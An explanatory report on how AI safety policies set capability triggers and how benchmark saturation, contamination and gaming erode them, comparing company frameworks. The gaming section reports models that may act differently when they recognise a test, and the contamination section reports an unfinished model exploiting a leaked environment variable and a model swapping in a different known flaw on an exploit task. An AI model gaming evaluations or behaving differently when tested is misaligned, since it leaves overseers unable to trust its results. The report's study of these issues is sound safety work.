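# Choosing capability triggers for AI that stay meaningful as benchmarks saturate

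## What a capability trigger is and what it must do

A capability trigger is an observable event, defined in advance, that obliges someone to review an AI model or to act on it. AI companies write such triggers into their safety policies, and legislators have begun to write them into law. Most of them guard against a short list of extreme dangers: help with chemical or biological weapons, large-scale cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research faster than people can keep the results safe. The underlying promise is conditional. As Karnofsky (2024), in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*, puts it, if a model has capability X, then protections Y must be in place, and the developer will delay the model if they are not. (Holden Karnofsky helped develop the idea and is married to the president of Anthropic, one of the first companies to adopt it.)

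Setting a trigger in advance matters for two reasons. First, a company with a finished model and waiting customers has strong incentives to find the model's risk acceptable. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) argue in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* that a limit fixed beforehand blocks that kind of reasoning, but they note that the company then gains by producing a low risk estimate. Second, some protections, such as security good enough to stop a foreign intelligence service from stealing a model, take a long time to prepare, so a trigger that first fires on release day is probably too late.

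### One rule, taken apart

A simple rule might require any model that scores above 50% on LiveCodeBench, a test built from programming-contest problems, to undergo dangerous-capability testing before release. The coding company Magic adopted a rule much like this. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, suggests the same test in its *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a fill-in-the-blanks policy for developers whose models trail the leaders. The template is a good guide to what the one-line rule leaves out.

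The feared harm is that AI takes over AI development and advances faster than the work that keeps it safe. The threshold is the level of capability at which that could happen. Nobody can observe that level directly, so the rule needs an indicator, which is what someone actually measures. Here the indicator is the share of programming contest problems solved, although the harm itself has little to do with such contests.

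Even this indicator is not fully specified. METR's reference score for LiveCodeBench is 48.8%, which the original version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet achieved on problems from April to June 2024 with one attempt at each. A developer who allowed several attempts could well have put the same model over 50%. A drafter therefore has to specify the number of attempts, the version of the test and the tools the model may use, or the developer will choose them later, after seeing the result.

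A trigger must also specify who acts and when. Under METR's template, a named team runs the tests during development and before deployment, and the developer consults an outside auditor about the scores every three to six months. If a model crosses the threshold, that team notifies the chief executive, the auditor and the staff that stricter measures apply immediately, whether or not anyone agrees that the score is alarming. A fuller evaluation must follow, with a written report on what the model reliably cannot do. A committee and an outside organisation review the report and decide which dangerous capabilities they can rule out. For any they cannot rule out, the developer must add safeguards or halt.

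METR asks for test tasks that are prerequisites of the dangerous capability, so that a model that fails them very likely lacks the capability. Passing such a rule-out evaluation is only weak evidence that a model has it. A model that solves 60% of contest problems, for example, may be nowhere near automating AI research. Its score only removes an easily obtained reason for thinking it can't, which justifies a closer look but little else.

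### Starting a review, or stopping a release

Some triggers start a review, while others impose safeguards or a halt, and drafters who treat the two alike tend to set one of them badly. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, says company policies use two thresholds in sequence. The first marks abilities that could enable extreme harm if the developer added no safeguards, and reaching it prompts closer assessment and often stronger baseline protection. The second determines whether the developer, with safeguards in place, may deploy the model or train it further. METR's template adds a screen before both, made of public benchmarks, that takes less work to run.

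A trigger that starts a review can tolerate many more false alarms than one that halts work, partly because a needless review takes up only some weeks of staff time. A needless halt delays a product and whatever good it would have done, a loss that Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, counts against any trigger that imposes burdensome protections. A review can also correct the false alarm that started it. If the coding score was misleading, the fuller evaluation will usually reveal that and the developer carries on. A review can't correct a miss, because a model that has the capability but scores below the review threshold never gets the fuller evaluation.

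The first line should therefore be low. METR tells developers to set it significantly below both human experts and the reference models. On ProtocolQA, a multiple-choice test about laboratory procedures, METR lists human experts at 79% and OpenAI's GPT-4o at 57.4%, which would put the line somewhere under 57%. But if the line is so low that every new model crosses it, the developer effectively has a rule to test every model. That may be a good rule, but the benchmark no longer affects which models get tested.

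Developers can also set safeguard triggers to fire early. Karnofsky recommends a buffer, in which the developer acts when tests suggest that the dangerous capability is near rather than waiting until it is clearly present. This gives the developer more time to prepare but leads to some expensive false alarms.

### Four kinds of threshold

The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) distinguishes four ways a drafter can define the threshold. Definitions closer to harm are harder to observe.

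| Threshold | What it limits | Closeness to harm | Ease of observation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | Arithmetic operations used to train the model | Distant: a proxy for capability, itself a proxy for risk | Easy, and possible to forecast before training |
| Capability | What the model can do | Intermediate: omits who uses it, and how | Moderate: depends on good tests |
| Outcome | Whether the model makes a specified harmful scenario possible | Closer: ties ability to a scenario | Hard: requires a judgement of what attackers could do without it |
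| Risk | Probability and size of harm | Closest | Hardest: no reliable estimates yet |

Some statutes already use compute as a trigger. Because better algorithms let developers build a dangerous model with less computation than before, a fixed compute limit misses small capable models. It also flags large harmless ones for evaluation. The Forum accepts compute only as an initial filter, the same role Koessler and colleagues had given it eight months earlier. The Forum's source for this point is another paper that Koessler co-wrote, so their agreement is weaker evidence than two independent findings would be.

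Older industries routinely use risk thresholds. Under American aviation rules, the probability of failures that would prevent safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. British nuclear regulators consider a member of the public's risk of death unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below one in a million. Aviation regulators work from empirical data and well-understood failure modes, which AI developers don't have.

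Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, show what the calculation would involve. For each route to harm they multiply three quantities:

expected harm = attempts per year × probability of success × harm per success

They then subtract the harm expected without AI and add up the differences across routes. In an invented example, criminals make 1,000 attempts a year at some type of attack, 2% succeed, and each success costs $1 million, so the baseline is $20 million. If a new model raises attempts to 1,500 and the success rate to 3%, expected harm becomes $45 million and the model accounts for $25 million of it. But if the success rate stayed at 2%, the model accounts for only $10 million. A difference of one percentage point in the success rate, which nobody can measure well, therefore more than doubles the estimate.

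The real inputs are less certain than that. For cyberattacks, the calculation starts from a published estimate of $500 billion in global damage a year, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Anterola and colleagues chose their own illustrative values for the success rates, attack volumes and effects of release conditions. For biological weapons, they conclude that the evidence is too thin to support any number.

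Their model shows that a capability threshold leaves out how an AI model is released. The same AI model does more harm when its weights are published than when it is available only through a vetted service, since anyone with the weights can remove the safeguards. An outcome threshold is meant to account for some of this context. It is met if the AI model would uniquely enable a particular attack scenario, which requires a separate test for "uniquely".

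Koessler and colleagues propose an approach that seems right for now, which is to decide how much risk is acceptable, model the routes from capability to harm, find the capability at which risk would pass the limit, and use that capability as the working threshold. The risk estimate then helps set the threshold but doesn't have to determine each release decision. The approach still depends on finding an indicator for the capability.

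### False alarms, misses and staleness

A false alarm occurs when a trigger fires but the danger it stands for is absent. Under the coding rule, a model might score above 50% because the test's problems were in its training data. A miss occurs when the danger is present but the trigger doesn't fire, or fires too late to help. For example, a model that could do serious AI research might score 45% because the testers gave it poor tools. A trigger is stale when its indicator no longer tracks its threshold because the technology or its setting has changed. Staleness is a source of both errors rather than a third type. If all new models solve contest problems, the rule fires constantly. If the danger now comes from large teams of AI agents, a trigger based on tests of single models may not fire when it should.

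Drafters would like to know how often each happens, but this is hard to estimate for AI because the harms are rare and, in their extreme forms, have not yet occurred. If we treat each release as an independent trial, thirty releases without a catastrophe are still compatible, at 95% confidence, with a nearly 10% chance of catastrophe per release.

*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) explains that tests establish only a lower bound on what a model can do, because real users may get much better performance from it than the evaluators did. Karnofsky doubts that anyone will ever fully rule out a dangerous capability. If a trigger hasn't been met, the model may be safe, or the tests may have missed a dangerous capability.

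Acting on a warning can also hide the evidence that it was right. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that predicts a dangerous fall in blood pressure within six hours. If clinicians respond to the warning with fluids and hydrocortisone and the patient's blood pressure doesn't fall, the prediction looks wrong in the records. The better the treatment works, the less accurate the warnings appear, so clinicians may stop trusting them.

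In *The early warning paradox*, Ellis, Palmer and colleagues (2025) looked for the effect in data from King's College Hospital in London. They compared two predictors of death within 24 hours. Age predicted deaths far better than haemoglobin, which did no better than chance, although low haemoglobin can be a sign of bleeding that kills quickly. They attribute this to doctors being able to treat bleeding but not age. The comparison is deliberately crude and doesn't prove that treatment accounts for the whole gap, but the mechanism applies directly to AI. If a developer restricts a model after a trigger fires and no attack follows, the developer can't tell from the record whether the restriction worked or there was never any danger.

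Medical researchers address this problem with randomised trials, giving the alarm to some wards and withholding it from others. Ellis and colleagues cite two trials of alerts for acute kidney injury in which doctors changed their treatment but patients did no better. In one of them, mortality at non-teaching hospitals was 15.6% with the alerts and 8.6% without. So a trigger may do no good even if everyone follows it. AI developers can't run an equivalent trial for catastrophic misuse, because they would have to release a dangerous model without safeguards to a control group.

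People can sometimes check whether a model had the capability, whatever happened afterwards. This works best for false alarms from review triggers, because a fuller evaluation follows each alarm. Misses mostly go undetected unless someone also runs the fuller evaluation on a few models that scored below the threshold.

### Precision against durability

Capability triggers are hard to design mainly because precise indicators, which are easy to verify, quickly become outdated, while descriptions of danger stay relevant longer but leave room for dispute.

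Anyone with access to a model can check whether it scores 50% on a named test. But tests become less informative through saturation (leading models score so near the maximum that the test no longer separates them) and contamination (the questions or answers get into training data). METR's template, written for developers behind the frontier, already listed OpenAI's o1 at 91.8% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. Clinical prediction models have a similar problem because patients and treatments change, and *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* argues that every such model has an expiry date, usually an unstated one. According to Karnofsky, when AI models fail easy tests, the results are reassuring under almost any reading of the threshold, but once models pass, the results are neither reassuring nor a clear sign of danger, and people have to argue about what the threshold's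 wording means.

Capability triggers are often worded too loosely for a test to show clearly whether a model has met them. Google DeepMind's cyber threshold of September 2025 refers to uplift (how much better people do with the model than without it) sufficient for "additional expected harm at severe scale". That phrase won't become obsolete as technology advances, but no test result will plainly satisfy it. OpenAI's "High" level refers instead to what the model can do, such as automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets". Anterola and colleagues point out that the same model could meet OpenAI's description without meeting Google DeepMind's.

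*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) points out that wording of this type also leaves open whether the attacker is a novice or an expert, whether the threshold concerns the model alone or the model in its surroundings, and what the baseline is. The baseline matters a lot because, if a developer compares each model with the AI already available, ten successive releases can each raise attackers' success by an unremarkable 5% and together raise it by 63%. The Frontier Model Forum calls this "risk creep". A baseline fixed at one date avoids this, but a developer who keeps to such a baseline may fall behind competitors who don't.

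Karnofsky proposes pairing each description with a "limit eval", the hardest relevant test that is feasible to run. For biological weapons, this might test whether a model can guide an amateur through a safe task as difficult as making the weapon. Such a test stays informative much longer than a quiz and clarifies what the description means. It is also slow and expensive, so developers would still rely on cheaper tests from month to month.

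METR handles the problem by describing the dangerous capability in the policy and putting the test scores in a companion document that the developer keeps up to date. This document gives the scores below which the developer is confident that a model lacks the capability, and the scores it would expect from a model that has it. The description can then stay the same for years while the scores change. METR's template requires a public changelog and a committee's approval for these changes, but its weakness is that the developer names the committee.

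## Checking whether a benchmark can still serve as a trigger

Whoever maintains a list of trigger scores has to decide, for each benchmark, whether a score still means what it meant when the drafter set the threshold. That meaning can change through saturation, contamination, or gaming, in which a developer changes the score without changing the capability. A reviewer can check for each problem separately.

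| Failure | Signs | Check | Usual error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saturation | Every new model passes the line, or the leaders bunch near the top | Compute confidence intervals and audit the answer key | False alarms at every release |
| Contamination | Scores drop on new questions, or the model reproduces the test's text | Compare old questions with fresh ones | False alarms |
| Gaming upwards | A jump on one test but not on its neighbours, or a score that depends on many attempts | Rerun with fixed settings and try related tasks | False alarms |
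| Gaming downwards | The score rises when outsiders change the tools or remove refusals | Have someone independent try for the highest score | Misses |

People who use benchmarks to compare products worry most about contamination, because it inflates the model's score. For a trigger that starts a review, the last row matters more, because the review can correct a false alarm but not a miss. A reviewer with only a week should probably spend most of it checking whether the developer got the model's best performance.

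### Saturation

Suppose a model solves 48 of 50 tasks. Its score is 96%, but those 50 tasks are a small sample of the tasks someone could have written, so its true success rate is uncertain. A standard formula, the Wilson interval, gives the 95% range:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

With p = 0.96, n = 50 and z = 1.96, the range runs from 86.5% to 98.9%. If the trigger line is at 90%, the model could be on either side of it.

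Suppose one model solves 48 of 50 tasks and a second solves all 50. If the models were equally good, two failures would both fall to the same model about half the time, so the scores give almost no reason to think the second is better. To have an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference between true success rates of 96% and 99%, a tester would need about 420 tasks for each model. This problem is called the ceiling effect. Models of quite different ability get almost the same score near the top because too few tasks are hard enough to separate them.

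The highest score a model can legitimately earn on a benchmark is often below 100%, because answer keys contain mistakes. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) puts the practical maximum on MMLU at about 93%, since around 6.5% of its questions contain errors. A trigger set at 95% on MMLU would therefore never fire on a legitimate score, and a model that reached 95% would more likely have seen the answer key than mastered the subjects.

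Test makers can badly underestimate how many errors their tests contain. The research group Epoch AI runs FrontierMath, a set of very hard, mostly unpublished mathematics problems with answers that a computer can check. Epoch first estimated from second reviews of a random subsample that about one problem in 20 needed correction. After OpenAI found more errors than expected while testing its models, Epoch screened the whole set with two AI models, and mathematicians checked the results. The changelog in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* lists 135 corrections and 12 removals in June 2026, affecting 42% of the original 350 problems. Epoch corrected 12 and removed 7 of the 50 problems in Tier 4, the hardest group. If the official answers to all 19 had been wrong, a mathematician who solved every problem correctly would have scored 62%.

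FrontierMath Tier 4 became saturated in 14 months. As henry (2026) recounted in *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* for the Chinese outlet QbitAI, the best score was about 5% when Epoch launched the tier on 11 July 2025. All the models' runs combined had solved three problems, and Epoch's website suggested that some of the others might resist AI for decades. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% and solved the one remaining problem that no AI had solved, and Epoch declared the tier saturated.

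That score fits 40 correct answers on the 41 problems that Epoch keeps private. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had scored 90.2%, which fits 37. With so few problems, a gap of three doesn't show which model is better at mathematics. A trigger set at 50% would have looked very demanding in July 2025, but by the following autumn both models were far above it. In Epoch AI's *Are AI benchmarks doomed?*, a researcher remarks that most benchmarks now saturate within months and that really good ones last a year or two.

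Tests of dangerous capabilities are saturating too. On 7 April 2026, Anthropic (2026) published the system card (the safety report that accompanies a release) for its model Claude Mythos Preview. The newsletter *Agentic AI* quotes Anthropic as calling Cybench, a set of hacking-contest challenges, "no longer sufficiently informative of current frontier model capabilities". OpenAI's two cyber tests for its "High" level were an internal set of hacking challenges and CVE-Bench. The company retired both in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published on 3 September, because models had saturated them. Models still have some room to improve on biology tests, but they have passed several of the thresholds that Anthropic and OpenAI set on those tests.

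| Test | Model and date | Score | Line or maximum | Developer's view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench: 35 hacking challenges | Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | 100% | Maximum 100% | Saturated |
| ExploitBench: attacks on 41 known browser-engine flaws | GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | 100% | Maximum 100% | Possibly inflated by contamination |
| TroubleshootingBench: 156 questions on failed laboratory procedures | GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | 48.4%, or 63.5% adjusted for refusals | Strong expert: 36.4% | May be approaching saturation |
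| Virology Capabilities Test: questions with images | Claude Mythos 5.1, second half of 2026 | 0.58 | Average expert: 0.221 | Necessary but not sufficient evidence |
| Two long virology tasks | Claude Mythos 5.1, second half of 2026 | 0.81 and 0.87 | Line: 0.80 | Necessary but not sufficient evidence |

TroubleshootingBench shows that a trigger can stop being useful before its benchmark saturates. Scientists wrote the questions from procedures they had used in their own laboratories, so a model can't just look up the answers, and Astra still gets more than a third of them wrong. But OpenAI set the threshold at the 80th percentile of 12 experts with doctorates, and Astra scores well above it. The benchmark could still rank models, but any model about as good as Astra will now cross the threshold, so a reviewer learns nothing when one does.

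Saturation can also make a trigger miss a large jump in capability. According to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?*, the released version of Mythos Preview was much better than OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at developing exploits, which are working attacks on software flaws. Many people who compared the two models concluded that their cyber abilities were about equal, partly because some tests used an earlier version of Mythos Preview and partly because both models scored close to the maximum on some benchmarks. A trigger meant to catch such a jump would not have fired on those benchmarks.

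### Contamination

Answers usually leak when someone posts the questions online, a paper includes worked examples, or people discuss solutions in a forum, and the developer later collects those pages as training data. A developer may also hold the questions legitimately. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and can see 28 of the 48 private problems in the original Tier 4, with their solutions.

Sometimes the leak is in the test's own files. One of OpenAI's biology tests asked a model which of five candidate proteins would bind to a target. The testers didn't tell the model that only one would, but some unfinished versions of Astra inferred this from an environment variable (a named setting on the test computer) whose name included "single_true". OpenAI found the leak by reading the transcripts and retired the test. The score would not have revealed it, since the released model got 0%.

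To detect an ordinary leak, testers compare a model's scores on the old questions with its scores on fresh ones of matched difficulty. A model that has memorised the old questions will do worse on the fresh ones. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports such a comparison. On Tiers 1–3, GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52% of the problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 42% of those whose solutions Epoch had held back. On Tier 4, it solved 25% of the problems OpenAI could see and 55% of those it couldn't. Neither gap was statistically significant.

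The ten-point gap looks like a leak and the thirty-point gap looks like the opposite, so neither is strong evidence. OpenAI had the solutions to 237 problems in Tiers 1–3 but not to the other 53. With groups of that size, the 95% range for the ten-point gap is about −5 to +25 points. The check found no leak, but it couldn't rule out a fairly large one. A drafter who wants this check to work needs to reserve many more than 53 fresh questions and assign questions to the two groups at random so that one group isn't harder than the other.

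A date split draws its fresh questions from events after the model's training data ends. OpenAI used one for ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, into working attacks. Astra scored 100% even at the lowest reasoning effort that OpenAI tried, and OpenAI suspected that memory had helped. In one task, Astra couldn't exploit the assigned flaw, so it recalled a different published flaw and used that to get in. OpenAI then built a second version from flaws that became public between June and August 2026, after Astra's knowledge cutoff. Astra still took control far more often than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and it found and used two previously unknown flaws.

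The contamination was probably real, and so was the capability. A reviewer who dismissed the perfect score as memorisation would have been wrong about the danger. A contaminated score doesn't show whether a model has the capability, so the reviewer needs other evidence.

New questions may also be harder than old ones, and the resulting drop in score would look like a leak. One way to check is to give both sets to an older model whose training ended before either set appeared. If it also scores lower on the new questions, they are harder.

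A canary string is a long random code that the test's author puts in every file. Developers can filter out any training document that contains it, and testers can ask a model to complete the code from its first few characters. A model that succeeds has almost certainly trained on the files. It may still have trained on the questions if it fails, because people who copy questions into a forum rarely copy the code.

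### Gaming

Some of the largest changes in a benchmark score come from legitimate choices about how to run the test. One is the scaffold (or harness), the software around a model that feeds it the task, stores its notes and runs its tools. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares the model's results on a set of unfamiliar puzzle games with two scaffolds. Astra scored 62.7% when it could carry forward only the notes it chose to write, and 99.9% when the scaffold also preserved its hidden reasoning between requests. At low reasoning effort, the two scores were 17.5% and 98.0%. The better result also cost less, at about $19,000 against $26,000. If a rule set a trigger at 80% on ARC-AGI-3 without specifying the scaffold, the developer could decide whether it fired by choosing which scaffold to use.

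The number of attempts matters nearly as much. A model that solves each task one time in five scores 20% on single attempts, but 67% if the tester allows five independent attempts and counts the best. The effect is usually smaller in practice, because a model tends to fail the same tasks repeatedly. In Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, GPT-5 Pro solved 13% of the problems in each of two runs and 17% across both runs combined. ExploitBench gives full credit if any of five attempts achieves complete control. This makes sense for measuring danger, since an attacker can also try five times, but the result isn't comparable with a single-attempt score.

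A model's token budget, the limit on how much text it may read and write, can accidentally cap its score. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records that Epoch raised its limit tenfold in November 2025 because models kept running into it. The rise from 5% to 97.6% on Tier 4 therefore spans both this increase and the corrections to the problems. Neither change comes close to explaining a rise that large, but a trigger clause that used a threshold from the original test would no longer refer to the same test.

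OpenAI had earlier announced two FrontierMath scores for o3-mini, one of 10% or less and one of at least 25%. Epoch's own run gave 11%, according to a comment on *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*. Epoch suggested that OpenAI might have used a stronger scaffold, more computation or a different selection of problems, but outsiders couldn't tell which.

Tuning to a test means training a model on tasks that resemble it. METR tested Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release and found it markedly better than Anthropic's earlier models at a contest in training a small language model on a tight budget. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had optimised the models' training for similar tasks. The model was still below expert level at open-ended research and conceptual argument. A jump on one test but not on related ones is the usual sign of tuning, though it isn't proof. The model may really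 have become better at the contest, but that wouldn't show that it had improved equally at research.

Unlike ordinary benchmarks, safety triggers also give companies a reason to score low, because a low score can spare them an obligation. A company can get one without falsifying anything, by using a basic scaffold, a small budget or a version of the model that refuses dangerous questions. Refusals alone lowered Astra's score on TroubleshootingBench from 63.5% to 48.4%. If the threshold had been 50%, the unadjusted score would not have set off the trigger. OpenAI published both scores. Anthropic ran several of its biology tests on an earlier version of Mythos 5.1 that had not been trained to refuse, and reported that even this version occasionally refused or underperformed. Models may also recognise that they are being tested and behave differently, and better test settings won't necessarily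 solve this.

### Ruling a capability out and ruling it in

Even a clean test can give strong evidence that a model lacks a dangerous capability but only weak evidence that it has one. As an invented example, suppose a reviewer thinks there is a 10% chance that a new model has a dangerous capability. A model with the capability would pass an easy prerequisite test 99% of the time, and a model without it would pass 60% of the time. A failure would lower the reviewer's estimate to about 0.3%, while a pass would raise it only to about 15%.

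As models improve, more of the harmless ones pass too. If 95% of them do, a pass raises the reviewer's estimate of the chance that a model is dangerous from 10% to only 10.4%. A failure would still be reassuring, but hardly any model fails, so a saturated evaluation can no longer be used to rule out danger. Passing it was never enough to show that a model is dangerous.

Anthropic faced this with Mythos 5.1. The model scored above the lines set for the virology tests, but Anthropic concluded only that it may have crossed the lower of two biology thresholds, which concerns helping people with basic technical training to make known weapons. Anthropic applied that threshold's safeguards anyway. The higher threshold concerns replacing the world-leading specialists needed to develop new weapons. Anthropic judged that the model had not crossed it, mainly because experts who had worked with the model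 found that it had few original ideas, produced overoptimistic plans and made errors that only a specialist would catch.

OpenAI judged Astra's cyber abilities in two stages. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* announced that OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had reached its highest level, "Critical", and the company tightened its internal controls at that point. The September system card then concluded that Astra had reached that level, based on benchmarks, OpenAI's own attempts to break into hardened browsers and operating systems with the model, and outside testing. This order seems right, because being unable to rule out the capability was enough to justify precautions, and confirming it took more work.

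Some tests can still provide reassurance. For its "Critical" biology level, OpenAI now asks models to predict unpublished results of laboratory experiments, so the answers can't have leaked from the literature. Astra's best score was 0.40 on predicting how mutations change a human protein (threshold 0.60) and 0.45 on predicting which bat coronaviruses can enter which animals' cells (threshold 0.75). OpenAI set these thresholds after internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, and it admits that choosing them was difficult. The results are reassuring only if a model would need these skills to design a dangerous pathogen, which the scores can't show.

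### What harder tests cost

In early 2026 a METR researcher, writing in a personal capacity, argued that fixed benchmarks were becoming unable to set an upper limit on a model's capabilities. Developers had long justified releases by pointing to tests their models failed, but the strongest models were now passing nearly all of them, including most of METR's own timed tasks. The researcher thought it likely that, at the current rate of progress, no benchmark from 2026 or earlier could rule out dangerous capabilities by mid-2027.

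Harder tests are possible but expensive, because testers have to pay people to do each task to learn how long it takes. The researcher estimated that 50 new tasks of 32 hours each, with two people per task, would take 3,200 hours of specialist work and could easily cost more than $1 million. Lee's figures are lower. METR pays programmers at least $50 an hour, so one person's attempt at a 160-hour task costs at least $8,000. At that rate, 3,200 hours would cost $160,000, so the million-dollar estimate assumes more than $300 an hour, which virologists and security researchers may well charge.

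Neither sum is large compared with what a leading developer spends on training a model, but time is a tighter limit. Lee doubts that many experienced programmers would take on tasks lasting several weeks, since many would have to leave their jobs to do it. Models also keep improving while the testers wait, so a benchmark can saturate before its makers finish it.

One reply to the researcher was to use problems that nobody has solved. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, selected 68 open problems from the collection associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős and asked five AI models to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. With a budget of $300 per problem, Astra solved 3% and the others solved none. Such a test needs no human baseline, and current models are far from the maximum score. But a solution can enter the training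 data once someone publishes it, so testers should try each problem on all current models at the same time. The test also covers only mathematics, so a drafter worried about biological weapons would learn little from it. Another person in the discussion objected that proving theorems resembles chess more than it resembles most human work.

Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) recommends giving up at least one feature of the older tests, which used only text, took an expert a few hours, were easy to grade and set tasks that experts did better than AI. For example, testers could enter AI work in contests where people already judge one another, such as prizes for research papers. Tests of this kind take more time and money to build, and the messier ones are harder to turn into a pass-or-fail threshold.

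Another reply was to stop building tests at some point and instead pilot the model on a comparable real task that needs doing anyway. A company worried about automated research could give a model a project meant for its staff and have them judge the result. The company would have paid for the project anyway, and it would be as hard as the work the trigger is about. Comparing two models would be difficult, however, because the second would have to repeat a finished project or start a different one.

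The researcher also raised a problem that no choice of test can solve. A more accurate upper bound is reassuring only while the models are still safe enough, and if they keep improving, at some point they won't be.

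## Capability triggers in AI companies' safety frameworks

By December 2025, twelve AI companies had published policies on severe risks from their models. METR compared them in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) and found capability thresholds in nine and conditions for halting development in eight. All nine companies with thresholds cover biological weapons and cyberattacks, so a drafter can compare several wordings of a trigger for the same danger. The wordings differ mainly in whether someone has to observe a score, an ability or a scenario that the model makes possible.

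### Scores, abilities and scenarios

Magic and xAI rely on numerical thresholds more than the other companies do. Magic's threshold for dangerous-capability testing, about 50% on LiveCodeBench, was barely a point above what Claude 3.5 Sonnet had already scored. This threshold makes sense as a test of whether Magic had caught up with the leaders, but any leading model of 2026 would exceed it.

Magic separately describes dangerous levels of capability in words. A model reaches the biological level, for example, if it helps a non-expert make a viable pandemic agent or helps an expert make a new one. Magic calls these levels illustrative, and it promised to develop detailed tests for them before deploying frontier coding models. The benchmark therefore only determines when Magic has to begin that harder work.

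xAI's framework sets out quantitative thresholds for malicious use and loss of control. But in the passage that *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* quotes, these are thresholds that xAI "may utilize". If a model exceeded one of them, an outsider could show that it had done so, but not that xAI had broken a promise.

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic define their capability triggers by what a model can do. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two levels, High and Critical. In biology, a model is High if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats, compared with the tools available in 2021. It is Critical if it lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can carry out the whole engineering process through connected equipment without human help. OpenAI must have safeguards in place before it releases a High model.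 For a Critical model, it needs safeguards during development, and must halt further development until it has specified them. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, OpenAI's leaders accept or reject them, and a board committee oversees the decisions.

The original framework also had Low and Medium levels. OpenAI could release a model rated Medium, but outsiders could see from the rating that the model was approaching High. For instance, OpenAI rated o1-preview Medium because the model could help experts with operational planning for known biological threats. When OpenAI dropped the Medium level in 2025, it gave up a public early warning that had placed very little burden on the company.

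Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. Each is the minimum set of capabilities a model would need to cause severe harm along a foreseeable path. The company pairs them with alert thresholds, which are early-warning levels on its tests. In May 2025, a model reached the biological level if it could "significantly assist a low-resourced actor" and so substantially increase that actor's ability to cause mass casualties. By December the biological level, like the cyber level, referred to additional expected harm "at severe scale" compared with a baseline without generative AI. The new wording specifies the baseline but drops a criterion that a laboratory trial could roughly measure.

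The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) also states its two weapons thresholds as abilities. The lower threshold is the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training, and the higher one is the ability to substitute for world-leading specialists.

Meta defines its thresholds by outcome. It will stop development if a model would uniquely enable one of Meta's catastrophic threat scenarios and the company can't mitigate the risk. In one scenario, small groups with low or moderate skills can consistently carry out complex laboratory procedures relevant to biological weapons. An advantage of this approach is that testers could stage a harmless version of that scenario. The word "uniquely" is a weakness, because if two developers release equally capable models, each can argue that its model enables nothing the other's doesn't.

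| Company | Indicator | Who judges | What follows | When tests saturate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magic | LiveCodeBench score | Magic, though anyone with access can repeat the test | Dangerous-capability testing | The trigger fires for every new model |
| xAI | Numeric limits | xAI | Possible halt to deployment | xAI has to choose new tests or limits |
| OpenAI (April 2025) | Described ability | Leaders, advised by the Safety Advisory Group | High: safeguards before release. Critical: safeguards during development, or a halt | OpenAI treats the level as reached if it can't rule it out |
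| Google DeepMind (September 2025) | Described ability, with alert thresholds on tests | Google DeepMind | Mitigations, or a halt if they are inadequate | Alerts fire for every new model, but the description stands |
| Anthropic (July 2026) | Described ability, argued from all the evidence | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Safeguards and a published risk analysis | Anthropic applies the safeguards as a precaution |
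| Meta | Scenario that the model would uniquely enable | Meta | A halt to development if mitigation fails | The scenario stands, but Meta needs harder trials |

### Words of degree

Descriptions of ability outlast benchmarks partly because they contain words like "significant". The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) finds that the Forum's members largely agree on one core threshold, which is whether a model significantly enables people with limited scientific expertise to obtain, produce or deploy biological threats, compared with other resources. Every company's version includes "significant", "meaningful" or a similar word, and the Forum accepts that developers must therefore judge for themselves how much uplift is acceptable.

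Suppose that 5% of novices can complete a difficult laboratory task with the tools of 2021, 12% can do it with AI models already on the market, and 15% can do it with a new model. OpenAI's wording uses the 2021 baseline, so the new model triples the success rate. Amazon compares a model with other publicly available research or tools, so the increase is only a quarter. OpenAI might well call the uplift meaningful and Amazon might call it immaterial, even if they agreed about every result.

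Microsoft says it chose qualitative thresholds because they are flexible. A model can reach Microsoft's High level by giving an expert meaningful uplift in developing and delivering a novel threat. At the Critical level, the expert develops a "highly dangerous novel threat". It is hard to imagine a test that could distinguish the two.

Anthropic has left less to judgement by specifying the comparison. In 2025 it assessed its lower threshold by asking how much more attackers could achieve with full access to the model than with the online resources available in 2023. It assumed the attackers had funding and up to a year, but no specialist knowledge at the start. A tester could run roughly that experiment, though someone would still have to decide what counted as significant help.

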